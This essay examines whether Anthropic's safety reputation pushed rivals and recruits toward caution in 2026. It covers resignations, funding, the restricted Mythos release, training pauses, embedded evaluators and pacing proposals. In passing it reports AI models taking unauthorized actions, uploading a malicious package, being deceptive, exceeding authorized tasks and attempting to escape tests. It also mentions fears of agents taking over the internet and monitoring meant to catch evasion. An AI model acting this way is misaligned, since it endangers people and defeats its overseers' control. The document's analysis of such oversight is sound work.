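Researchers can change employers in weeks, so they may be able to influence AI companies sooner than governments, which may need years to agree on limits. Amodei's main evidence for a race to the top is the pressure that recruits put on the companies they turn down. A reputation for safety can also attract people and money that would otherwise have stayed out of AI development. These people then speed up that development, and their shares give them a reason to defend it.

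### Who moved, and why

In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, joined Anthropic to do much the same job. Fortune (2024) took this as a sign that a commitment to safety might become more important in hiring, where companies had mostly competed on pay and access to chips. In 2026 Jacob Coxon, who trained new models, left OpenAI because of Anthropic's reputation for caring more about safety, and joined Anthropic, according to Philbrick (2026).

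These cases show that the reputation matters to some researchers, but not how many. Amodei wrote that many recruits joined because of a responsible practice, but he gave no number and did not explain how the company had recorded their reasons. Counting moves between companies would not show how many either, because career records rarely include a motive and Anthropic was also offering shares that were rising fast. Mowshowitz explained that the rise was so steep that the company booked a loss of about $80 billion on notes that converted into shares.

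The evidence on retention is also thin. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that Anthropic had largely avoided public resignations over safety until September 2026, and that OpenAI had drawn most of the criticism. In at least one exception, an Anthropic safety researcher quit earlier that year, warning that the "world is in peril". Fortune (2026) counted at least five notable safety-motivated exits or mass statements from frontier companies since 2023. That count omits anyone who left quietly, and it gives one person's resignation the same weight as a letter with a thousand signatures.

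In the July 2026 letter, employees across the frontier developers asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Fortune put the number of signers at more than 1,100 in one article and more than 1,300 in another, which gives a rough idea of how many worried people work at these companies. Neither figure is a count of safety researchers, because some signers work on making models more capable. Any such count would depend on who qualifies, and METR's staff and their critics could not agree on that even for METR's own small team.

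### Whether rivals changed anything to win recruits

To confirm Amodei's account, outsiders would need evidence from rivals, such as an internal message proposing to change a practice because a candidate had cited it. No such evidence has become public. OpenAI credited Anthropic and Meta with parts of its own framework, but it was referring to their written policies, not to recruits it had lost.

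OpenAI's history after Leike left does not fit the theory well. That August Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI. He thought the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, in 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under one leader, and Johannes Heidecke left after two years as head of safety systems. A merger might give safety staff more say in how researchers build models, so it isn't necessarily a retreat. But when safety-minded employees leave for Anthropic, their old company has fewer people arguing for caution. It may improve in response, or it may become a place where such people no longer want to work.

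There is better evidence that companies respond to their current staff. Nolan reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training while they investigated their models' unauthorized actions, partly because employees were increasingly concerned. But the incidents alone were reason enough to pause. OpenAI also told reporters that on August 28 it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

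Moving fast can also help a company hire. In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Holden Karnofsky predicted that if Anthropic slowed down, its rivals would have a better chance of hiring people who want to be at the frontier and win.

Karnofsky compared efforts to influence AI companies to a farm animal campaign he had helped fund. Activists persuaded food companies to promise to use only cage-free eggs, and he guessed that the companies had kept about half of those promises, perhaps more. The campaign worked because the change was cheap and the protests were embarrassing. By this logic, pressure from recruits should spread inexpensive safeguards but have little effect on anything that would make a company fall behind in the race. This fits what happened. Several companies adopted biological filters, but rivals either did not copy Anthropic's original promise to pause alone or added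 exceptions for competitors.

### Early money and later money

Several of Anthropic's first investors were worried about AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long funded research on catastrophic risks, led the $124 million round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, another major funder of AI safety work, also took part. Sam Bankman-Fried, then a prominent donor to similar causes, led a $580 million round in 2022, months before his cryptocurrency exchange collapsed. Moskovitz may have thought he was funding a more cautious company than the one that emerged, judging by what he later recalled of Amodei's intentions.

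By the time of its October 2026 prospectus, Anthropic had raised $141 billion, according to Mowshowitz. The first two rounds made up about 0.5% of that, but they may have mattered more than any later round because they paid for the work that persuaded larger investors to take the company seriously. If worried investors had refused to invest in 2021, Anthropic might have found the money elsewhere, started later or never started.

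Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. The base offering was 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That is roughly 115 times Anthropic's first two funding rounds combined. The price rose 17% on the first day, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion.

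It is unclear how much of this demand came from Anthropic's reputation for safety. People may buy shares because they trust the company with a dangerous technology or because they expect its revenue to grow, and the price does not show which. Mowshowitz found that the prospectus played down Anthropic's willingness to make costly sacrifices, which suggests that the company did not expect restraint to be a strong selling point.

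Amodei does not claim that investors push rivals to be safer. Investors' money has a much clearer effect on the pace of development, because Anthropic spends heavily on computing power to train stronger models.

Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The pledge reduces their personal gain from a high share price. But if some of the money goes to AI safety groups, organizations that should be scrutinizing Anthropic could come to depend on its success for funding.

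### Coxon's resignation and the replies

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He thought that OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were racing anyway because they believed no rival would be as responsible. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that his post had 169 million views by September 13, 28 times as many as Leike's 2024 resignation from OpenAI.

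Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested. He therefore had nothing to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation, although he still held shares in OpenAI. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared what pressure would do later, and he thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* noted that he called the safety work inadequate to the pressure around it, not fake.

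Coxon's career is a good example of the mechanism critics fear. Anthropic's reputation for safety attracted someone whose job was to make models more capable. But he had been doing similar work at OpenAI, so his move shifted effort between companies without adding to the industry's total. When he left the industry, that total fell by one person's work.

Two colleagues who stayed agreed with much of what he wrote. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that senior employees tend to be more worried than junior ones.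 He thought commercial pressure and the fear of less responsible competitors kept companies from stopping.

These replies are evidence against the idea that a job and shares keep employees silent. Hubinger and Marks made alarming statements about their employer's product while the company was preparing to sell stock to the public. But neither left, so the replies do not settle whether a financial stake affects what employees do, as opposed to what they are willing to say.

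Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. But on television he insisted that Coxon had not been complaining mainly about Anthropic. According to Soares, Coxon rejected this almost immediately. Coxon's post had named both companies, so Amodei's description was misleading.

### Robinson's resignation and Bengio's call

In early October David Robinson resigned from OpenAI, where he had led the writing of the safety reports for major launches. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports that after three and a half years he was among its longest-serving employees. He argued that OpenAI had grown by trial and error, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. He said this method "guarantees periodic failures" that get bigger as models become more capable.

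Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which use layers of backup and slow planning so that one mistake cannot cause a disaster. He praised his former colleagues' intentions but wrote that AI companies did not know how to work this way (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring. Robinson repeated his criticism of the company's "broken" culture in an interview with Scott Simon (2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

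Robinson's job was to tell the public about risks, which makes his complaint especially relevant to the value of working inside a frontier company. People often cite roles like his as a reason to join one, but he concluded that his company was still moving too fast to take enough care.

Five days after the news of Robinson's resignation, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, asked researchers who prioritize safety to leave frontier AI companies. In *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026), he granted that they had real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he thought their work was not slowing the race enough and sometimes gave way to the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

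Bengio also said that for years he had played down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the possibility that his life's work might do harm. He called this motivated reasoning, a term Shaya Zarkesh also used when he wrote to his former colleagues at Anthropic. Bengio's account suggests that attachment to the work itself can bias people, as holding shares can.

Yoshua Bengio offered an alternative in LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit he founded, which aims to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. He was recruiting as well as warning when he wrote that groups like his lacked time and "people like you".

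### What a safety researcher can do inside and outside

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, left a grantmaking foundation in November 2025 to join Anthropic and help write the document that describes how Claude should behave. Before he started, he set out the arguments for and against joining. He thought there was a double-digit percentage chance that AI would destroy humanity's future, and that a wiser world would not let any company, including Anthropic, build superintelligence with present knowledge.

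Carlsmith joined anyway because he judged that Anthropic probably did more good than harm. Frontier companies can do some useful things better than others can, such as modeling good testing practices and sharing credible evidence of danger, and he thought Anthropic was unusually likely to do them. He was less sure that Anthropic did more good than harm than he wanted to be, but he added that this need not decide whether to work there, because a person can do good work inside a harmful institution.

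He took several of the objections seriously:

- Anthropic already employs a large share of the people who worry about AI safety, which could lead to groupthink and leave fewer people willing to criticize it.
- Employees may have to limit what they tell the public.
- A salary, shares and constant contact with colleagues can change what people believe.
- Joining can signal more approval of the company than a person feels.

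Carlsmith took precautions against some of these. He negotiated the freedom to publish without approval, except when writing about his own work at Anthropic, and planned his finances so he could afford to leave. Such precautions are easier for someone with an established reputation than for a new graduate. He had no remedy for the concentration of talent and said he accepted that downside.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, a decision he explained in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). He thought even holding AI progress at its present pace could be a win, but doubted that the public would demand restraint while only the companies could see what was happening at the frontier. He warned that a company might lose control of its systems without anyone outside knowing. He argued that independent checks could change that and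 give companies a reason to address the risks. He also described safety researchers who felt trapped because they might take part in enormous harm if they continued, but less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped.

The better choice depends largely on the job. An engineer who builds a biological filter has to work with the product, and an outsider probably could not have done what Anthropic's classifier team did. An evaluator gains more from independence. METR's finding that Anthropic's evidence could not confidently rule out misalignment carried weight because METR did not work for Anthropic. Embedded evaluators may have some advantages of both positions, though they need the company to grant them access.

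The case for staying is much weaker for someone whose main task is to make models more capable. That person has to believe that keeping Anthropic competitive does more good than the added speed does harm. A safety researcher needs to believe only that the work makes a model safer than it would otherwise have been. Even this justification can fail if the work mostly helps a company release the next model sooner, as Bengio fears.

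### Where the people and money would have gone

In response to the critics' main charge, Karnofsky told Wiblin that if everyone who thinks AI is very dangerous stayed away from AI companies, he expected progress to slow only slightly, because other companies would take most of the investment and much of the talent. He would have welcomed the slower progress but thought the loss of careful people would outweigh it. His family's stake in Anthropic gives him an interest in this conclusion, and he gave no estimate to support it.

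Researchers could test part of it by recording where Anthropic's employees worked before, and comparing how many came from other frontier developers with how many came from universities, nonprofits or unrelated industries. Coxon would count in the first group and Carlsmith in the second. A large first group would suggest that Anthropic had mostly moved existing talent around, while it would be more likely that the company had added to the race if many employees came from outside frontier developers. Researchers could similarly ask early investors what else they had planned to fund. But no record can show what a recruit from a university would have done five years later if Anthropic had never existed.

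A safety researcher who joins a frontier company now probably gives up better alternatives than one who joined in 2021. Back then, someone who wanted to study large models for safety reasons had few places to do so outside the companies that built them. By 2026, METR was examining unpublished evidence from several developers, and LawZero had public money to hire with, though its $200 million was about 1/700 of what Anthropic had raised.

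## The restricted Mythos release and the 2026 proposals to slow down

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic withheld a powerful model from most customers, and in November it delayed the training of another. These decisions gave outsiders something more concrete to judge than the company's reputation among recruits and investors. Its rivals took comparable steps, in some cases before Anthropic did. It is hard to tell who influenced whom, because a series of hacks by AI agents pushed all of the companies toward such measures.

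### Holding back Mythos

Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026. In April, the company gave it only to selected organizations because it was so much better at hacking than earlier models. This program, Project Glasswing, was meant to let these organizations secure their own software before attackers had anything similar. On June 9, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model.

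The public thus waited about four months for a model of this strength. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports Amodei's view that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a rival could have caught up in that time. Amodei later listed the delay among the decisions that had hurt Anthropic commercially, but he gave no figure, and the company's rapid growth makes any loss hard to see.

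Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but could not establish much practical gain in finding them. Because attackers need to exploit flaws, while defenders mainly need to find and fix them, these findings support the decision to keep the model from the public better than they support the claimed benefit to defenders. The best evidence for that benefit is still Firefox's record month of security fixes, which Anthropic itself reported.

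The head start was also fairly short. In August, four months after Project Glasswing began, OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks.

Holding Mythos back for its hacking ability was one of Anthropic's clearest acts of restraint in 2026. The RSP was meant to produce such restraint, but it played little part in this decision. The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so it did not require Anthropic to hold the model back, and the company's leaders did so at their own discretion. This fits Holden Karnofsky's view that committed companies will do useful things beyond their written policies.

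Limiting who could use the models did not prevent accidents during testing. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the real public library of Python software, according to Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. The model also took unauthorized actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute.

### Whether rivals restricted their models too

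OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request. The government had treated Anthropic more harshly. On June 12, three days after Fable 5's launch, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and did not let them return until July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) described the result as a licensing system in practice.

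The government's request is a common cause that explains OpenAI's limit on GPT-5.6 at least as well as Anthropic's example does. Anthropic may have helped prompt the request by showing officials how capable such models had become. If so, it influenced OpenAI through the government, much as DuPont influenced other chemical companies through the Montreal Protocol. OpenAI adopted stronger safeguards for Astra because its own framework called for them.

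There is little evidence that Google held back a model as Anthropic did. Google's framework has a critical level for cyberattacks, but that does not show that the company has restricted anything.

Anthropic has kept part of the arrangement even though the emergency that prompted it has ended. In November it released the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, and as Claude Mythos 5.2, which organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use. This lets Anthropic sell to both groups.

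### Pauses after the summer's hacks

OpenAI was the first to announce a pause in training. On August 20, *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that the company was slowing development and releases because of concerns about security and alignment. Anthropic disclosed its own pause around the start of September. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in late July. Its pause was longer than OpenAI's, which had lasted two weeks.

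Both companies also asked METR to review their incidents. OpenAI introduced monitoring that could trigger an automatic pause, and Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also said it had moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April.

Nolan thought the two companies now seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety, without slowing so much that customers would leave. That is close to what Amodei means by a race to the top. But each company had just had an alarming failure, and employees across the industry had signed the July letter on pacing. A popular anonymous account, which many believe belongs to an OpenAI researcher, credited that letter for the pauses. Amodei, his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki had all signed it, so the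 pressure did not come from one company on the other.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, welcomed the pauses but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". Outsiders knew about the pauses mainly because the companies had announced them.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorized.

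Anthropic had held back Mythos mainly because of what people might do with it, whereas OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model itself behaved. OpenAI did so before Anthropic's late-November pause on new releases. It gave up a product it had been ready to launch, but the loss was limited because GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November.

OpenAI was also early to describe how it checks models that only its own staff use. In August it began to require monitoring of internal research on its strongest models, and in November it described alignment tests before and during internal use. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), Anthropic disclosed on November 30 that it had limited full internal deployment of one frontier model until it had done more tests.

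OpenAI's lead on this practice is narrow. Before OpenAI or Anthropic wrote these accounts, METR, an outside evaluator, had persuaded all four companies in its February and March pilot assessment to give it access to their most capable internal models.

### Amodei's September plan

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, called for an industry-wide slowdown on September 6, shortly before Amodei argued for a slowdown himself (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* links to Pachocki's essay as evidence that AI was starting to build its own successors.

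Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of misaligned agents could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wrote that pacing meant companies would take enough time to align and protect their models, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so, but that it did not mean halting training or technical progress.

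His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with government help where the law made coordination difficult.
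3. Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks and considered them essential for verifying any promise to slow down.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk endorsed the idea of slowing down that month, when the four biggest AI companies all endorsed it within nine hours of one another. Endorsing a slowdown is easy, and Altman's endorsement was conditional. Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that he told employees OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading companies. In October he explained to staff three proposals the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that it would be difficult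 to get every frontier developer to agree on one of them.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

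The companies also pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Amodei wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to his own first step. Anthropic's commitment came first and may have influenced the accord, but the officials who wrote it had other reasons to want outside checks after a summer of hacks. The pledge is weaker than Anthropic's promise, because a company might satisfy it with an auditor who visits once a year and has far less access than an employee.

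### Evaluators inside the companies

On September 18, Anthropic named its first partner, the consulting company Accenture, which would test models and their safeguards through Faculty, its specialist AI business. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that nobody had yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. There was also no settled way to pay for them.

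On October 15 Anthropic said it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also named SecureBio as an evaluator and said the company was in early talks with Hugging Face, among others. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. This rule is useful, but shares are only one kind of financial tie. Accenture, for example, earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, which gives it an interest in good relations with AI developers.

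Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and space in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that Anthropic could not veto the employees' conclusions. The company could still require them to remove some sensitive details.

Those removals were extensive. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers knew what kind of material was missing but had to trust METR's interpretation of it.

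Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it worked from a shared center that also hosted some of those employees. Gyges thought an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. He also considered METR too small for the task and pointed out that Anthropic could end METR's access at any time.

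METR's critical October review of Anthropic's evidence on misalignment, published a month after Gyges wrote, weakens his objection about independence. His objection about authority still stands, because a bank cannot expel a supervisor who finds a problem, and a government backs the supervisor's orders to fix it.

Anthropic was the first to commit to embedded evaluators and the first to let them in. OpenAI announced its own pilot with METR and three other organizations on November 16, about a month after METR's team started at Anthropic. This is the best recent example of a rival adopting a specific practice soon after Anthropic did. But OpenAI had signed the accord in the meantime and was already working with METR, so Anthropic's example was probably only part of the reason for the pilot.

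### The delayed training run

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns by predicting large amounts of text. Anthropic wanted the time to better protect the model's weights from theft and to work on the model's alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

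The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, in addition to dozens it had already transferred. Rojas reports that the company's pause on the general release of new frontier models would last until it had improved the classifiers that block misuse.

Amodei called six weeks substantial in a field where companies are so close together. The delay looks smaller when compared with Anthropic's own pace. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that pace would otherwise have lasted a year, and Anthropic lost six of the 52 weeks completely, progress over the year would still be about 1.8 times as fast as before (2 × 46/52). The true loss is smaller, because Anthropic continued its smaller experiments and expected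 them to recover some of the time.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. The rise may have had other causes, but there was no sign that investors feared a costly setback.

Anthropic also had stronger models than those it had released. On December 4 it published figures for three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model, on Anthropic's internal measure of capability, according to the Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The delay therefore postponed the model after these three, and Anthropic could keep studying or using the ones it had.

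### Fourteen days before a model helps build the next

Anthropic's other new step is to wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it for research on making models more capable. A model with a hidden fault could pass it on to its successor, and the wait gives staff some time to find the fault first.

Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait. Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026) put his proposal at 60 to 90 days and described Anthropic's own wait as experimental. Anthropic is imposing on itself less than a quarter of the minimum wait it would impose on everyone. This is consistent with its view that some restraint is too burdensome for one company alone, but it also means that the voluntary wait tests very little of the burden a legal one would create.

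The wait is one part of a wider proposal for federal law. Amodei listed five elements:

- risk assessments for commercial models
- mandatory testing by government agencies or organizations they license
- evaluators with employee-like access
- a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement
- a block on training or deploying models past certain thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match

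The last element is close to the promise in the original RSP, but it would bind every company by law. Amodei also opposed shielding companies from liability for harm merely because they had complied with AI regulations, and Mowshowitz strongly agreed.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit capability

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own. "We need limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people", Altman wrote in a statement quoted in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). The limits could rise as people gained confidence in safety measures. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) summarized the proposal as safeguards before each step up in capability.

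Pachocki had already published an essay on November 22 proposing shared limits based on perplexity and other measures, so OpenAI was not improvising in response to Amodei. Perplexity describes how uncertain a model is when it predicts the next word or piece of a word. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1, while a model with a perplexity of 2 is as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely answers.

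Companies usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss. OpenAI has measured its recent models on its private code, which it keeps out of their training data. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1, and the typical probability the models gave to the correct next piece rose from 37% to 47%.

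Under Pachocki's plan, companies would agree not to pass a first limit until their ability to monitor AI behavior had reached a concrete milestone. Because pretraining comes early, a company could tell that it was nearing the limit before it had a finished model. Biology tests, by contrast, have often left Anthropic unsure whether even a finished model was dangerous.

Pachocki conceded that the measure is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026) pointed out that outsiders could not check OpenAI's figures, and that Altman and Brockman had not mentioned a role for government. The two executives did disclose that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, apparently separately from the August pause, and said this had put the company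 at a real competitive disadvantage.

### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 by publishing the company's own loss figures since 2023. He welcomed the idea of pacing but had several objections to the measure. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) summarizes these objections.

One objection is that loss doesn't measure what models learn from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though o3 has the higher capability score, 149 against 137.

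Kaplan also thought companies could easily manipulate the number by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse while the model remains just as capable. And because a limit on pretraining wouldn't restrict reinforcement learning, companies would do more of it, which he thought might be more dangerous. Anthropic has thousands of environments in which models practice tasks for rewards, and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

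Besides loss, he proposed tracking a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. He also wanted embedded evaluators to take part, which would address a gap in OpenAI's plan.

These are strong objections, and Pachocki had already accepted part of the argument. But Anthropic's capability index is also internal, so using it would replace one company's private measure with another's. Computing power would not be a simple substitute either. Another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 had each used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, less than people often assume, though some had advanced the frontier.

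Pachocki continued to press for an agreement. In a December 7 interview with MIT Technology Review, quoted by The Rupture Brief, he said the industry had to set "a stopping point".

### Which steps cost something and which can be checked

The table gives the company that made each move public first. Either company may have adopted a practice privately before announcing it.

| Step | First to announce | Matched by the other? | Costly? | Checkable by outsiders? |
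|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting a model because of its hacking ability | Anthropic, April | Partly, at the government's request | Yes, but no figures | Yes, from release dates and access |
| Pausing some training after incidents | OpenAI, August | Yes, within weeks | Yes | Mostly from company accounts |
| Cancelling a planned release over alignment | OpenAI, September | Partly, through Anthropic's limit on one model's internal use | Yes, about a month or more | Partly |
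| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic, September | Yes, with a pilot in November | Some loss of secrecy | Yes, though with redactions |
| Publishing pretraining loss | OpenAI, November 22 | Yes, on December 4 | Some loss of secrecy | Not the figures themselves |
| Delaying the next pretraining run | Anthropic, November 30 | Not known | Yes, at least six weeks | Through embedded evaluators |
| 14-day wait before using a model in capabilities research | Anthropic, November 30 | Not known | Modest | Through embedded evaluators |
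| Shared limits on capability | OpenAI, November | Only in principle | Not yet | Not as proposed |

Neither company consistently led. They matched each other fastest on pausing training and publishing loss figures, taking about two weeks in each case. OpenAI took about two months to follow Anthropic on embedded evaluators. Publishing figures does not require a company to stop building, and the pauses spread only after each company had its own reason for alarm. This resembles older industries, where less burdensome practices spread easily and more burdensome ones usually needed a shared threat or a law.

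Amodei's delay is a better test of his theory because he says no incident caused it. If OpenAI or Google postpones a comparable run without a new accident or a government order, that would be good evidence that one company's restraint can spread to others. Anthropic will also be tested in January, because it has promised to wait longer if its safety work is unfinished. It has not published the standard that the work must meet, so outsiders would have to rely on METR's team to learn whether it had kept that promise.
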